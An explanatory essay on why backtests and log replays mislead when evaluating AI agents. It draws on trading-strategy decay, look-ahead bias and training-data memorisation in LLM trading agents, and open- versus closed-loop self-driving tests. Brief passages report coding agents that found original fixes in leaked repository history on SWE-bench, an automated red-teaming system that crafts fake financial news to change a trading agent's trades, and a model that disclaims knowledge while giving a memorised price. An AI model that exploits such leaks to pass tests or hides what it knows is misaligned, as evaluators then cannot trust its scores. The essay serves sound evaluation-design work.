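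Such a shift is hard to detect as it happens, even though it is easy to see on a chart ten years later. If a strategy's true Sharpe ratio drops from 1 to 0, an investor needs about six years of new returns for an 80% chance of distinguishing the drop from bad luck at the usual 5% significance level.

Engineers often use a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, to detect a change sooner. Suppose the customer-service company wants to know when its agent's harm rate doubles from 1% to 2%. It keeps a running score and updates it after each conversation:

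new score = max(0, old score + *x*)

Here *x* is ln(0.02 ÷ 0.01) ≈ 0.69 for a harmful conversation and ln(0.98 ÷ 0.99) ≈ −0.01 for a harmless one. While the harm rate stays at 1%, the score tends to drift back to zero. If the rate doubles, the score tends to climb, and the company investigates when the score passes a chosen level.

With that level set at 5, a false alarm occurs about once in 60,000 conversations, and the company notices a doubling after about 1,100. Lowering the level to 3 cuts the delay to about 600 conversations but raises the false alarm rate to about one in 7,000. At level 5, a failure that doubles from 1 to 2 in 10,000 conversations takes about 110,000 conversations to detect. In both level 5 cases, customers suffer about 22 harmful conversations before the alarm.

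That assumes the company knows at once which conversations were harmful. The company may take weeks to discover that a refund was fraudulent, and the score can't rise until then. Economists face the same problem with recessions. The committee that dates US recessions announced in December 2008 that one had begun in December 2007. A backtest of a trading rule that reduced risk on the official starting date would be using information that wasn't available until a year later.

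### When a new policy changes how people behave

A decision based on a backtest can itself change the conditions that were tested. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that past regularities are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, because people's behaviour depends partly on what they expect the policy to be. This is now known as the Lucas critique.

The classic example is the relation between inflation and unemployment. Suppose that

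unemployment = 5% − 0.5 × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

and that people have long expected inflation of 2%. In years when inflation happened to reach 4%, firms found that their prices had risen faster than the wages they had agreed, so they hired more people and unemployment fell to 4%. A government that studies those years might decide to keep inflation at 4% permanently. Once workers expect 4%, they ask for higher wages and unemployment returns to 5%. The old data were accurate, but they came from a time when 4% inflation was a surprise.

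The company could make the same mistake with refunds. Suppose its current agent asks for a photograph of the damage whenever a customer claims more than $50, and the log shows that only 1% of claims between $50 and $200 are fraudulent. The company decides to stop asking for photographs for claims below $200. But the fraud rate may have been low because having to send a photograph deterred people from making false claims, and the log doesn't record claims that were never made.

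This problem is more serious than those importance weighting can handle. Weighting assumes that a customer will respond the same way to the same messages, whichever agent wrote them. Lucas's argument implies that the customer may also respond to what other customers have said about the agent, or may be someone who would never have started the conversation under the old policy.

Lucas recommended building models from things a policy doesn't change, such as what people want and what they can afford. The company could apply this by simulating customers with goals, including some who want money they aren't owed, instead of assuming that future customers will write what past ones wrote. The simulation would still depend on guesses about those goals. If a change is small and customers don't notice it, past patterns of behavior may hold well enough.

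### August 2007

Reactions can be much faster when many traders follow similar rules. In the week of 6 August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable computer-driven hedge funds suffered losses that were nearly impossible according to their models. These funds bought shares they expected to do relatively well and bet against a similar value of shares they expected to do badly, so that movements in the whole market would largely cancel out. They lost heavily on Tuesday and Wednesday, although the overall market moved little, and continued to lose on Thursday. On Friday, prices recovered much of the lost ground. By the following week, newspapers were reporting that several funds had lost between 5% and 30% for the month.

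Khandani and Lo couldn't see the funds' trades, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same general kind. Every day it buys the previous day's losing shares and bets against the winners, in proportion to how far each share's return was from the average. It usually earns money because some of the previous day's price movements reverse. While a large fund is selling everything it owns, the losers keep losing, so losses from the strategy are a useful sign of forced selling. The simulated strategy lost heavily in the same week as the real funds.

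Khandani and Lo infer from this that at least one large fund sold its positions in a hurry, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage-related investments. The sale lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned and raised the prices of those they had bet against. Those funds then lost money and cut their own positions, which moved prices further in the same directions.

Borrowing made the spiral worse. Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own money and holds positions worth $800 million. If prices move against it by an average of 1%, it loses $8 million, or 8% of its capital. To bring its positions back to eight times its capital, which is now $92 million, it must close $64 million of them. Those trades add to the losses of every fund that holds the same shares.

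Khandani and Lo (2011) returned to the question using detailed transaction records. From their simulations, they infer a brief bout of selling on the morning of 1 August and a longer one from the market's opening until 1 pm on 6 August. A simulated strategy that earns money by trading quickly with impatient buyers and sellers was profitable before and after the week of 6 August but not during it. They conclude that traders who normally do this withdrew starting on 8 August.

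The evidence is indirect, and Khandani and Lo called their first account tentative. If it is right, the funds' backtests had a flaw that no fund could have found by checking its own rule more carefully. Each backtest treated prices as independent of the fund's trades, which was nearly true for one fund but not for all the funds that had found the same rule in the same data. The risk depended on how many others were using similar rules and how much they had borrowed, which historical prices didn't show. The simulated strategy had shown no stress during the market turmoil of August 1998, when far less money followed such rules.

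### Trading agents built on language models

People now also use language models to trade, and the first backtests of these agents repeated some mistakes that traders had learned to avoid. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, list published agents tested on as few as three companies' shares for three months. Many of the tests used Tesla or Amazon, which researchers now know did very well. Leaving out companies that failed creates survivorship bias, which makes almost any rule for buying shares look better.

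Li and colleagues first repeated an earlier test of an agent called FinMem. The test covered about six months from October 2022, and the table gives the percentage gain or loss over that whole period.

| Share | Buy and hold | FinMem as first reported | FinMem rerun with GPT-4o-mini | FinMem rerun with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | −20.5 | 61.8 | 19.9 | 5.3 |
| Netflix | 43.1 | 36.4 | 32.5 | 16.2 |
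| Amazon | −13.3 | 4.9 | 2.8 | −20.1 |
| Microsoft | 21.2 | 23.3 | −7.1 | 12.8 |

The reruns did worse than originally reported in every case. Part of the gap may come from trading costs, which earlier papers hadn't fully specified. Changing the model also made a large difference, and the more capable GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o-mini on three of the four shares. Results that vary this much from one run to another are weak evidence of which agent is better.

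The researchers then built a testing framework, FINSABER, with two decades of data on more than 100 shares, including those of companies that had since left the market. In these longer tests, the advantages that earlier papers had reported shrank considerably. The agents were too cautious when the market was rising, so they earned less than somebody who simply held the shares. When it was falling, they took too much risk and lost heavily. A six-month test can't reveal both faults if the market moves mostly in one direction.

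FINSABER is itself a backtest, and the models may have read about some of these years in training. That should have helped the agents, so their poor results are more convincing than good ones would have been. But GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024, so the results may not apply to today's much stronger models. Testing practice is still uneven. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 trading systems and found that proper separation of past and future data was reported for only 50, controls for survivorship bias for 48, and trading costs for 47.

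### What carries over to other agents

Unlike rival traders, most users of an AI agent aren't competing with it. Traders who copy a profitable rule use up its profit, but a customer who gets a correct delivery date takes nothing away from the next customer who asks. The part of the decay that McLean and Pontiff attribute to copying therefore has no counterpart in ordinary conversations, and it would be wrong to apply their 58%, or the banks' 73%, as a standard discount to replay results. Customers may even adapt in ways that help the agent, such as learning to include their order number, which could make live results better than the replay predicted.

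Changes in who uses the agent can still make a replay misleading. Suppose the agent causes harm in 0.1% of order questions and 2% of billing disputes, and disputes make up 5% of the log. The replay gives a harm rate of about 0.2%. If the agent handles disputes so well that their share grows to 20%, the rate rises to about 0.5%, even though the agent is no worse at either task. The company can anticipate this by reporting the two rates separately and calculating the overall rate for different mixes of requests, but it can't do so for a kind of request that isn't in the log.

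The agent's tools and even its model may also change after the test. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that vendors update hosted models, so the version a firm tested may not be the one it is running. Unlike a shift in the economy, this kind of change has an exact date, and the firm can often detect it quickly by recording the version of every component and replaying a fixed set of episodes each day.

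Attackers are the users who most resemble rival traders, since they gain from the agent's mistakes and share what works. People designed the attacks in a log for the old agent and its defences, and a replay can't adapt them to the candidate. The candidate may resist all of them and still fail against someone who spends an afternoon looking for its particular weaknesses. Ren and colleagues' AutoRedTrader system writes fake financial news and refines it according to how a trading agent reacts. Of the fake items, 69% reached the agent's decision and 26.7% changed the trade. These figures don't show how much the refinement added, which would require a comparison with the unrefined items.

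Many copies of an agent acting at once can recreate the conditions of August 2007, even without competing, if they share a limited resource. Suppose the agents of several companies use one parcel-tracking service, which can answer 1,000 requests a minute and normally receives 600. If every agent retries each failed request twice after a brief fault, the service receives up to 1,800 requests a minute and stays overloaded, so the requests keep failing. Two retries would look harmless in a replay of any single episode, so a tester has to run many agents together against a service with a realistic limit to find the problem. Copies can also fail together because they share a model, so a second agent built on the same model may approve the first agent's mistakes.

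People may also check an agent less as they come to trust it. Suppose the present agent proposes improper refunds in 1% of conversations and the staff who review its proposals catch 80% of them, so 0.2% of conversations lead to harm. The candidate proposes improper refunds in only 0.5%, and a replay that assumes staff will still catch 80% would predict a harm rate of 0.1%. But if the staff relax because they so rarely see a mistake, and catch only 50%, the rate will be 0.25%, which is higher than with the present agent. Replay can measure how often the candidate proposes improper refunds, but not how often staff will catch them. To measure that, the company could occasionally add known bad refunds to the staff's queue, with payment disabled, and record how many they stop.

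## Experiments on information leaking from the future

A replay can make an agent look better than it is by giving it information that nobody had at the time. Traders dealt with this problem, called look-ahead bias, long before language models existed, and they can remove its older forms by cleaning their data. Language models add a form that cleaning the data can't remove, because a model may have read about the test events during training.

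### Three old leaks in market data

Official figures change after publication. Suppose a government reports in April that employers added 200,000 jobs in March, and a year later corrects the number to 120,000. A rule that sells shares when job growth falls below 150,000 would not have sold that April. A backtest that uses the corrected figure would show the rule selling then and avoiding any fall in prices that followed.

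The members of a share index also change, so a backtest on only the current members suffers from survivorship bias. In *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems*, Nguyen and Pham (2026) cite an older estimate that this bias adds 0.9% a year to the measured returns of mutual funds, and they say the effect is larger for individual shares.

Timing errors are the easiest to make in code. Suppose a share opens at $100 and closes at $104, and the rule is to buy any share that rises more than 3% in a day. Nobody knows until late in the day that the rule applies, but a carelessly written program may still record the purchase at the opening price and count the 4% rise as profit.

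The remedy for all three is point-in-time data, meaning data exactly as it stood on each past date. ALFRED, a public archive, keeps every version of US economic statistics that the government published. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) used it to build 258 monthly snapshots of the economy, each containing only the figures that were public by then. For shares, the tester also needs the list of companies that traded on each date, including those that later failed, and the time each signal became available.

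A replay can exclude later information only if someone kept the old versions of the records. A customer-service company that overwrites its order records can't accurately replay last March, because its database now shows which parcels eventually arrived. If it also deletes the records of customers who close their accounts, the replay will leave out many of the people its agent served worst.

Researchers who apply language models to finance often ignore these problems. Kong, Lee and colleagues reviewed 164 conference papers for *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) and found that 26.8% mentioned look-ahead bias and 1.2% mentioned survivorship bias. Not all such papers run a backtest, so the figures probably overstate the neglect.

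### When the model remembers the outcome

A tester can control what a language model reads during a test, but not what it learned in training. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured what models remembered by asking them for past share prices, economic figures and interest-rate decisions. Most questions offered four possible values. They left out numerical questions that a model could answer by repeating the previous month's value, so guessing would score about 27%. GPT-5 scored 76%.

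*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 2,000 questions about market history, none of them multiple-choice. The models averaged 85% on questions about prices and 93% on questions about how shares had reacted to particular events. A price answer had to be within 1% of the true price to earn full marks.

A model that can recall a price when asked may not use it when trading. Li and colleagues therefore also ran five published trading agents, all built on GPT-4o, in two six-month periods. The first, from April to September 2021, was well within GPT-4o's training data. The second, from July to December 2024, came after its stated cutoff of October 2023. The market rose between 13% and 14% in each period, but the agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower in the second. Ren and colleagues repeat this result in their survey of November 2026.

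Two periods with similar market returns can still differ in difficulty for a trading agent. The comparison in *Profit Mirage* doesn't include an agent whose model had equally little information about both periods. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) adds one by running a trading agent over the same two periods on ordinary models and on commercial models, called Pitinf, whose effective cutoff is January 2020. The table gives each strategy's return minus the return from holding the same five technology shares, in percentage points.

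| Strategy | 2021 | Late 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.3 | 4.0 | −15.3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Pitinf-Large | 6.0 | 7.3 | 1.3 |
| Buying recent winners | 8.0 | 5.8 | −2.2 |
| Random trades | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |

The ordinary models lost most or all of their lead and Pitinf-Large kept its own, as one would expect if memory had produced the difference. But random trading, which doesn't use memory, also did 10 points worse in the second period, so whatever caused that drop could also explain a large part of the ordinary models' fall. The test also covered only five shares, which is a very small sample. And DeepSeek 3.2 may have known something about late 2024, because Qian and colleagues found that its financial knowledge ended in the third quarter of that year.

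Comparing forecasts within the same period is more convincing because market conditions are then the same for all of them. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) estimates, for each company and date, how likely it is that the model saw the outcome in training. The model's forecasts from Bloomberg headlines tracked the next day's returns more closely where that likelihood was high. An increase of one standard deviation in that likelihood strengthened the link between forecast and return by about a third. Ren and colleagues add that the effect vanished for dates after the training cutoff.

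Memory doesn't always improve a forecast, though. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *FinCutBench*, asked GPT-5.6-Sol for companies' quarterly earnings per share. It came close for 87% of the results published while its financial knowledge was still good, and for 31% of those published after that knowledge had faded. The researchers then asked the model to forecast earnings using only the information available before each quarter began. Its errors grew between the two periods, but no more than those of an older control model. The model apparently made little use of what it remembered when it had recent accounts and company guidance. However, the researchers also asked four models to rank shares by expected return, and the models' advantage over the older model shrank significantly in the later period for American shares, though not for Chinese shares.

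### Hiding names and dates

Removing names and dates from an episode may prevent a model from recognising it. In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) asked GPT-3.5 whether news headlines were good or bad for a company's shares, then asked again with the company's name and products replaced by "Blahblahblah". A simulated trading strategy bought the shares after headlines the model rated good and bet against them after headlines it rated bad.

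Glasserman and Lin expected trades based on the original headlines to earn more during the years covered by the model's training, because the model could draw on training data about what happened next. Instead, trades based on masked Reuters headlines earned more, averaging 0.138% a day before trading costs, compared with 0.107% for the originals. A second collection of headlines showed a similar difference, but it was only borderline significant. Glasserman and Lin attribute the difference to a distraction effect, in which information about a company from the model's training interferes with how it interprets the headline.

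One of Glasserman and Lin's examples suggests how this happens. When Pfizer agreed to buy the drug company Allergan for $160 billion, GPT-3.5 called the news bad for Allergan's shares, but it called the masked headline good. The shares rose 6% in the next trading period, then fell 15% six months later when the deal collapsed. GPT-3.5 may have drawn on training data about the collapse, which happened too late to help predict the next period's return. Glasserman and Lin think that most of the distraction came from knowledge of the future, since the difference was not statistically significant for headlines from after the training data ended.

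Information from after the recorded conversation can make a candidate model look better or worse in a replay than it is. It could look worse if, for example, it has information about a later product recall and refuses to help a customer whose question about the product was ordinary at the time.

Masking is also hard to do thoroughly. Ren and colleagues report that *The Memorization Problem* (2025) found that models could work out hidden company names and dates from small clues. In a customer-service log, the clues might be a product's price or a complaint about a particular storm. Removing all of them would also remove facts the agent needs to answer.

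Jia tested how much the date alone affects a model's predictions. Models received a monthly snapshot of the economy and predicted which way shares would move. One version of the snapshot had no date or other identifying context, and another added only the date. Jia compared how often each model predicted a fall in 11 crisis months, such as those after September 2008, with how often it did so in 36 calm months. Adding the date significantly widened the gap between the two rates in all six models from 2026, in four of the five from 2025, and in none of the three from 2024 where this could be measured.

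In another version, Jia put a false date on real data, usually five and a half years from the true one. The models that had reacted to dates tended to predict falls when the false date was during a crisis, even though the data came from another time.

Telling a model to forget what came later works no better. Qian and colleagues added "Assume that today is [past date]" to the prompt and told the model to answer as it would have then. The share of GPT-5's answers that included a claim to already know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. When the date was set to the last day of 2020, one answer included a disclaimer that Intel's share price at the end of January 2021 was unknown, then gave the exact price, $55.51, as its prediction.

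Testers also cannot remove leaked information from a backtest by asking the model which answers it knows and dropping those questions. On facts from before its knowledge cutoff, GPT-5 answered 75% of the questions correctly after saying it did not know the answer, compared with 33% on facts from after the cutoff.

### Models trained only on older text

The most direct remedy is to train a model only on text published up to a chosen date. Ren and colleagues describe ChronoGPT-Instruct, a family of models with one for each year. A trading strategy based on it had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, against 1.53 and 1.76 for two models without this restriction. If knowledge of the future explained the whole gap, between 54% and 62% of the unrestricted models' performance would be genuine. The true share is probably higher, because part of the gap may exist only because the restricted model is less capable.

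The main drawback of models trained only on data from before the test date is that they are weak. Training a new model from scratch for every test date is expensive, so researchers keep these models small. Qian and colleagues tested three such families, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and found that they scored close to chance on financial facts from both before and after their cutoffs. These models avoid look-ahead bias partly because they contain little factual knowledge. Benhenda's results for Pitinf-Large, which has more than 500 billion parameters, suggest that such models need not stay small, but Pitinf-Large is proprietary.

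A more basic difficulty for a safety test is that a model trained on older text can't stand in for the candidate being tested. A trader who wants to know whether headlines predict returns can use any model that reads headlines well, but the customer-service company wants to know how one particular candidate will behave.

### Subtracting the memory

FinCAD, a method that Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, propose, keeps the model and suppresses its memory as it writes. At each word, the software runs the model twice, once with the financial data for the day and once with an instruction to recall what happened to that share. It then combines the two sets of scores for possible next words:

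adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with data − α × score from memory

Suppose the data gives "buy" a score of 2.0 and "sell" 1.5, while memory gives them 3.0 and 0.5. With α = 0.5, "buy" gets 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 3.0 = 1.5, and "sell" gets 1.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.0. The model had favoured buying because of a memorised price rise, but after the subtraction it sells. The software raises α for shares and dates where the model's memory is unusually confident, and sets it to zero where there seems to be nothing to suppress.

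In backtests covering 2010 to 2020 on five well-known shares, FinCAD lowered the final value of portfolios run by the model Qwen2.5-14B by 45% on average. In 2025, after the model's cutoff, it had little effect. The 2025 result mainly shows that the method usually switches off when it should. It doesn't show that the suppression is harmless when active, and there are signs that it may not be. With Nvidia shares, the model turned $100,000 into $1.09 million without FinCAD and $237,000 with it, while simply holding the shares would have produced $1.38 million. Some of the drop with FinCAD may come from damage to the model's judgement rather than the removal of foreknowledge, and Li and colleagues say they can't separate the two. On general tests at a fixed α, four of five models lost less than two points on average, but one lost 21 points on a set of school mathematics problems.

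FinCAD may be more useful for comparing models. Li and colleagues ranked eleven models by their backtests on the earlier decade and checked the ranking against results in 2025. The average correlation between the two was 0.78 with no remedy and 0.85 with FinCAD. The two easiest remedies lowered it, to 0.55 for masking names and 0.48 for a stronger instruction to ignore later knowledge. This evidence is limited because all eleven models were small and 2025 is only one year.

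The method needs the model's scores for each possible word, which companies that rent a model often don't have. It also changes the model under test, so a safety result would apply to the altered version.

### Testing only after the cutoff

A tester can avoid the problem by using only events from after the model's training data ended. StockBench, which Chen, Yao and colleagues published in 2025, does this with shares in the Dow Jones index from March to July 2025. Nguyen and Pham report that most of the agents did no better than holding the shares.

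StockBench covers only five months. Over that period, luck alone gives an annualized Sharpe ratio a standard deviation of about 1.5, so the test can't distinguish a good strategy from a worthless one with any confidence. It also becomes less reliable for newer models, because those trained in 2026 have probably read about the spring of 2025. Ang, Azimbayev and Kim (2026) build investment systems from agents and state in *The Self-Driving Portfolio* that such systems "cannot be completely backtested".

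The customer-service company can collect enough test data from after the cutoff sooner than a trader can. A market has only one history, so a trader who needs five more months of data has to wait five months. The company may have tens of thousands of separate conversations in a single month after the cutoff, which is enough to test for fairly rare failures, although one month of data would miss anything seasonal.

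A model's cutoff can be hard to establish. Developers usually state a date, but the model's knowledge may end earlier. Llama-3.3-70B has a stated cutoff of December 2023, but Qian and colleagues found that its accuracy on financial facts fell to chance after mid-2021. Jia found that models' knowledge ended up to eight months before the stated cutoff. One likely reason is that people keep writing about a month for years, so the newest months in the training data have the least text about them. Relying on a stated date that is too late wastes some usable test data but doesn't contaminate the result.

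A stated cutoff that is too early is more dangerous than one that is too late, because a tester who trusts it will include at least some weeks that the model partly knows. In *FinCutBench*, Li and colleagues used 200 questions about each month to find when a model's accuracy reached its later, lower level. That month was June for both GPT-5.6-Sol, whose stated cutoff was 16 February 2026, and GPT-6-Astra, whose stated cutoff was 30 April. The estimate for Sol is less certain, since repeating the analysis on random samples of the questions gave dates from March to June. For one Gemini and two Claude models, the measured month matched the stated one.

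It is safer to start the test period after the model's release, because a fixed model can't have learned about later events. But the company then has to wait longer for results, and in the meantime it must either delay the new model or use it without the test.

### Checking the backtests that agents build

Agents can now write backtests, and they can reintroduce the old leaks when they do. *FinCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on this work. A second model played an investor who had a particular strategy in mind and revealed its details only when asked. The agent had to find its own data on the web, use nothing from after a set date, and deliver a backtest and a report. Programs then checked the dates of the data, looked for trades based on later information, and recalculated the reported results.

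None of the 120 agent sessions passed. Agents delivered the strategy the investor wanted in 25 sessions. In 15 of these, they also kept their data within the permitted dates, and in 14 of those 15 the backtest was also free of look-ahead errors. The recorded trades did not reproduce the reported returns in any of these 14. Across all sessions, which included some with a model that had no tools, the simulated investor was nevertheless satisfied in 23%, and a language model acting as judge would have accepted 11%.

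Checks of this kind are easy to repeat, and their results are hard to dispute. The agents could also learn from the checks' feedback, and one agent with a lasting memory eventually passed all ten tasks. But a program can only inspect data, code and trades. It could miss a leak if an agent chose to test Nvidia because it remembered how well the shares had done, since every date in the agent's files could still be correct.

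### The same leak in coding, search and forecasting

The benchmark SWE-bench Verified tests whether a coding agent can fix a known bug in a real software project, starting from the code as it was before developers fixed the bug. In September 2025, users reported that the test environments still contained later parts of each project's history. Some agents had listed that history and found the original fix. They may not have been trying to cheat, since programmers often read a project's history. The benchmark's maintainers then removed the later history from the environments. It also needs to be removed from replays of real coding sessions.

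That change stopped answers from leaking through the files, but not through training. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, partly because leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. Using newer tasks helps for a while, as using newer market data does.

An agent that can search the web during a test may find the answers there. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Scale AI, 2025) showed that search agents reached copies of the test, with answers, on the site Hugging Face for about 3% of questions on three well-known benchmarks. Blocking the site lowered accuracy on the affected questions, but testers can block only the copies they know about.

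Limiting a search to old pages does not reliably keep out later information. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), by Paleka, Goel and colleagues, examines tests in which AI systems "forecast" events that had already happened. Kong and colleagues cite its finding that a search restricted to pages from before 2020 still returned results shaped by the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Search engines rank old pages partly by how many people later clicked on them or linked to them, so the ranking contains information from the future. Many pages also keep their original date after somebody edits them.

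The choice of questions can also give away answers. Suppose a tester in 2026 collects old questions that already have an answer, and one of them is whether a company will go bankrupt before 2030. The answer must be yes, because "no" would not be certain until 2030.

Forecasting researchers have two sound ways to deal with these leaks. They can save copies of web pages over time and let the system search only those copies, or they can ask about events that have not happened yet. ForecastBench takes the second approach, which removes every leak described here but makes the researchers wait for the answers. By 2026 both methods were well established, but testers who used saved copies to avoid the wait still couldn't fully rule out a leak.

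For the customer-service company, a tool connected to a live system can leak information from the future just as live search does. If the candidate replays a conversation from March and its order tool reads today's database, the candidate will see that the missing parcel turned up in April. It may then refuse a refund that it would have granted in March, and a grader who knows about the parcel would count the refusal as correct.

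### A famous incident as a test

Most of the company's conversations are private, so a candidate's training data is unlikely to show how they ended unless its developer included the company's logs. Look-ahead bias is therefore probably a smaller problem for ordinary replay than for backtests of trading strategies. Incidents that became public are the exception, and they are also the kind of episode that developers most want to replay.

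Suppose that last year fraudsters got thousands of refunds from the company's agent by claiming that a courier strike had destroyed their parcels, and that newspapers explained the trick. The candidate's training data includes those articles. In a replay of the incident, the candidate refuses every false claim. It may have learned to check claims of mass losses against the courier's records, which would also protect the company from the next trick. Or it may have learned only that stories about courier strikes are fraudulent. It would then still pass the replay, but it would pay out when somebody invents a warehouse flood and turn away honest customers during a real strike.

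The nearest evidence on how leaked information would affect replays of safety incidents comes from trading. In *Profit Mirage*, Li and colleagues trained two small models on three years of financial data that included the test period. Accuracy on that period rose from 52% to 72% for one model and from 55% to 77% for the other. On data neither model had seen, accuracy fell by about a fifth. Training concentrated on one kind of data may distort results more than a few articles among billions would, so the size of the effect may differ for safety incidents.

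In another experiment, Li and colleagues altered the information given to the five trading agents, for instance by removing an earnings report or replacing the prices with random ones. Between 69% and 82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same. Some of those predictions may also have been reasonable given the altered information, and the experiment did not include dates after the cutoff for comparison. But Jia's experiment with false dates supports the view that the agents relied on what they already knew, since the models there followed their knowledge of a period even when the data they were given contradicted it.

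The company could test for this effect by replaying incidents that never became public alongside those that did. Suppose the candidate avoids the harm in 19 of 20 published incidents but only 12 of 20 unpublished ones. The unpublished incidents might be harder, so the company should also run an older model whose training ended before any of the 40 took place. If the older model does equally well on both sets, the candidate's better score on the published incidents probably comes from reports of them in its training data, and 12 of 20 is the better guide to how it will handle new incidents.

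## Recorded and responsive worlds in self-driving tests

Even when a replay leaks nothing from the future, the people in it can't respond to the candidate. Self-driving car researchers have studied this more directly than anyone else, because they can test the same software on a fixed recording and in a simulator where other cars react. A self-driving car is also an agent that can injure people, so the difference between the two tests matters for safety.

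### Replaying a driving log

A car with cameras and other sensors records a driving log in ordinary traffic, and software then works out the position and speed of each nearby road user at each moment. The public simulator nuPlan uses 1,300 hours of such driving, in 15-second scenes. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways of running a scene. In open-loop mode, everything follows the log, including the tested car. The planner, the software that chooses the car's path, only proposes a path for the next 8 seconds, and the simulator measures how far that path is from the one the human drove. In non-reactive mode, the planner controls the car while all other road users keep to their recorded paths. In reactive mode, the other vehicles respond to the car according to a simple formula.

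Replayed traffic that cannot react may hit a tested car that brakes cautiously. Suppose the recorded car and the one behind it are both travelling at 15 metres per second (34 mph), 18 metres apart, and a pedestrian far ahead is walking toward the road. The recorded driver waits four seconds before braking. The tested car brakes at once, slowing by 3 metres per second every second, while the replayed car behind continues at 15 metres per second, as it did in the log. After *t* seconds the gap has shrunk by ½ × 3 × *t*² metres, so after about 3.5 seconds the replayed car hits the tested car at a relative speed of about 23 mph. A real driver who braked just as hard one second after the tested car would have stopped 3 metres behind it.

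nuPlan penalises only collisions that are the tested car's fault, which reduces this problem. But a rule that excused every crash from behind would also excuse a car that braked for no reason.

Recorded traffic can hide danger too. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, give the example of a car that cuts in just ahead of another. This looks safe if the second car stays on its recorded path, but a real driver might brake suddenly or swerve. Dauner and colleagues also mention that objects can appear out of nowhere in front of the tested car if it drives faster than the recorded one.

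### Matching the human and driving well

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 models to steer from camera images in the CARLA simulator. The open-loop test measured the average squared difference between each model's steering angle and an expert's. In the closed-loop test, each model steered the car on 25 trips, and the researchers counted how many it completed. In a town and weather that the models had not trained on, the correlation between steering error and completed trips had a magnitude of only 0.39, even after the researchers excluded the half of the models with the largest steering errors. Of two models with similar average steering errors, one crashed on every trip and the other completed most of them. The model that crashed had made a large but brief mistake in a turn, which hardly affected its average.

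The correlation rose to 0.54 when the recordings included drives in which random noise had pushed the car off course, and to 0.77 with images from two extra side-facing cameras. Both additions provided some of the views a car sees after drifting from the expert's path. A customer-service company could do something similar by replaying conversations in which the agent has already made a mistake, such as quoting the wrong delivery date, to see whether the candidate corrects it.

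Dauner and colleagues found an even worse mismatch when they ran planners on 1,118 nuPlan scenes. All scores below are out of 100. The closed-loop scores rise with progress and comfort, and drop sharply if the car causes a collision or leaves the road.

| Planner | Open-loop | Non-reactive traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned, ignores other traffic) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
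| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| IDM (follows the lane and keeps its distance) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed (tries 15 versions of IDM's rule, picks the best) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid (PDM-Closed plus a learned forecast) | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| The human's recorded path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

PDM-Open predicted the human's path better than any other planner but was one of the worst at driving. In one scene, IDM drove safely but got a low open-loop score because it took a different lane from the human. PDM-Open took the human's lane, but its small errors built up until it left the road.

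A planner's open-loop score may have little to do with how it drives, as PDM-Hybrid shows. Its learned forecast changes the planned path only beyond the first two seconds, and the simulator never uses that part to steer. PDM-Hybrid therefore drives exactly as PDM-Closed does, but its open-loop score is twice as high. An early version won the 2023 nuPlan competition, which averaged all three scores.

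The closed-loop scores also have weaknesses. PDM-Closed chooses its path with a scoring function that closely resembles nuPlan's, which may account for some of its score of 92. The human's path loses 14 points when the traffic becomes reactive, probably because the simulated cars no longer leave the gaps the human used.

A planner can get a good open-loop score without seeing the road. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) showed that planners could match the best results on nuScenes, a popular collection of driving logs, using only the car's status, such as its speed and acceleration. Most of the driving in nuScenes is simple, so carrying on as before is usually close to what the human driver did. Measuring how closely a candidate agent's replies resemble the old agent's would have the same flaw, since the candidate could score well by repeating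 common phrases.

This trick works less well in harder scenes. *DriveE2E* (2025) rebuilt real traffic in a simulator and tested five planners. The one that relied on the car's own status had the largest open-loop error and also drove worst. Still, the planner with the smallest open-loop error, VAD, was not the best driver. UniAD drove best, with a success rate of 47%.

### Which replay scores predict better

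NAVSIM, a newer test, drops the comparison with the human's path. The planner commits to a path for the next four seconds, and the simulator moves the car along it while all other traffic follows the log. Each scene then gets a score:

score = no collision × stays on the road × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) ÷ 12

Each part of the score is usually between 0 and 1. A car that causes a crash can get 0 for the whole scene. A car that makes only 80% of the possible progress but otherwise drives perfectly gets (5 + 2 + 4) ÷ 12, or 0.92.

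Wang and colleagues found eight planners with published results on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test with 220 short routes and reactive traffic. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.90. The older measure, average distance from the human's path, hardly predicted Bench2Drive results for seven planners. (Wang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.36, but their own table gives −0.14. A perfect predictor would score −1, since smaller distances are better.)

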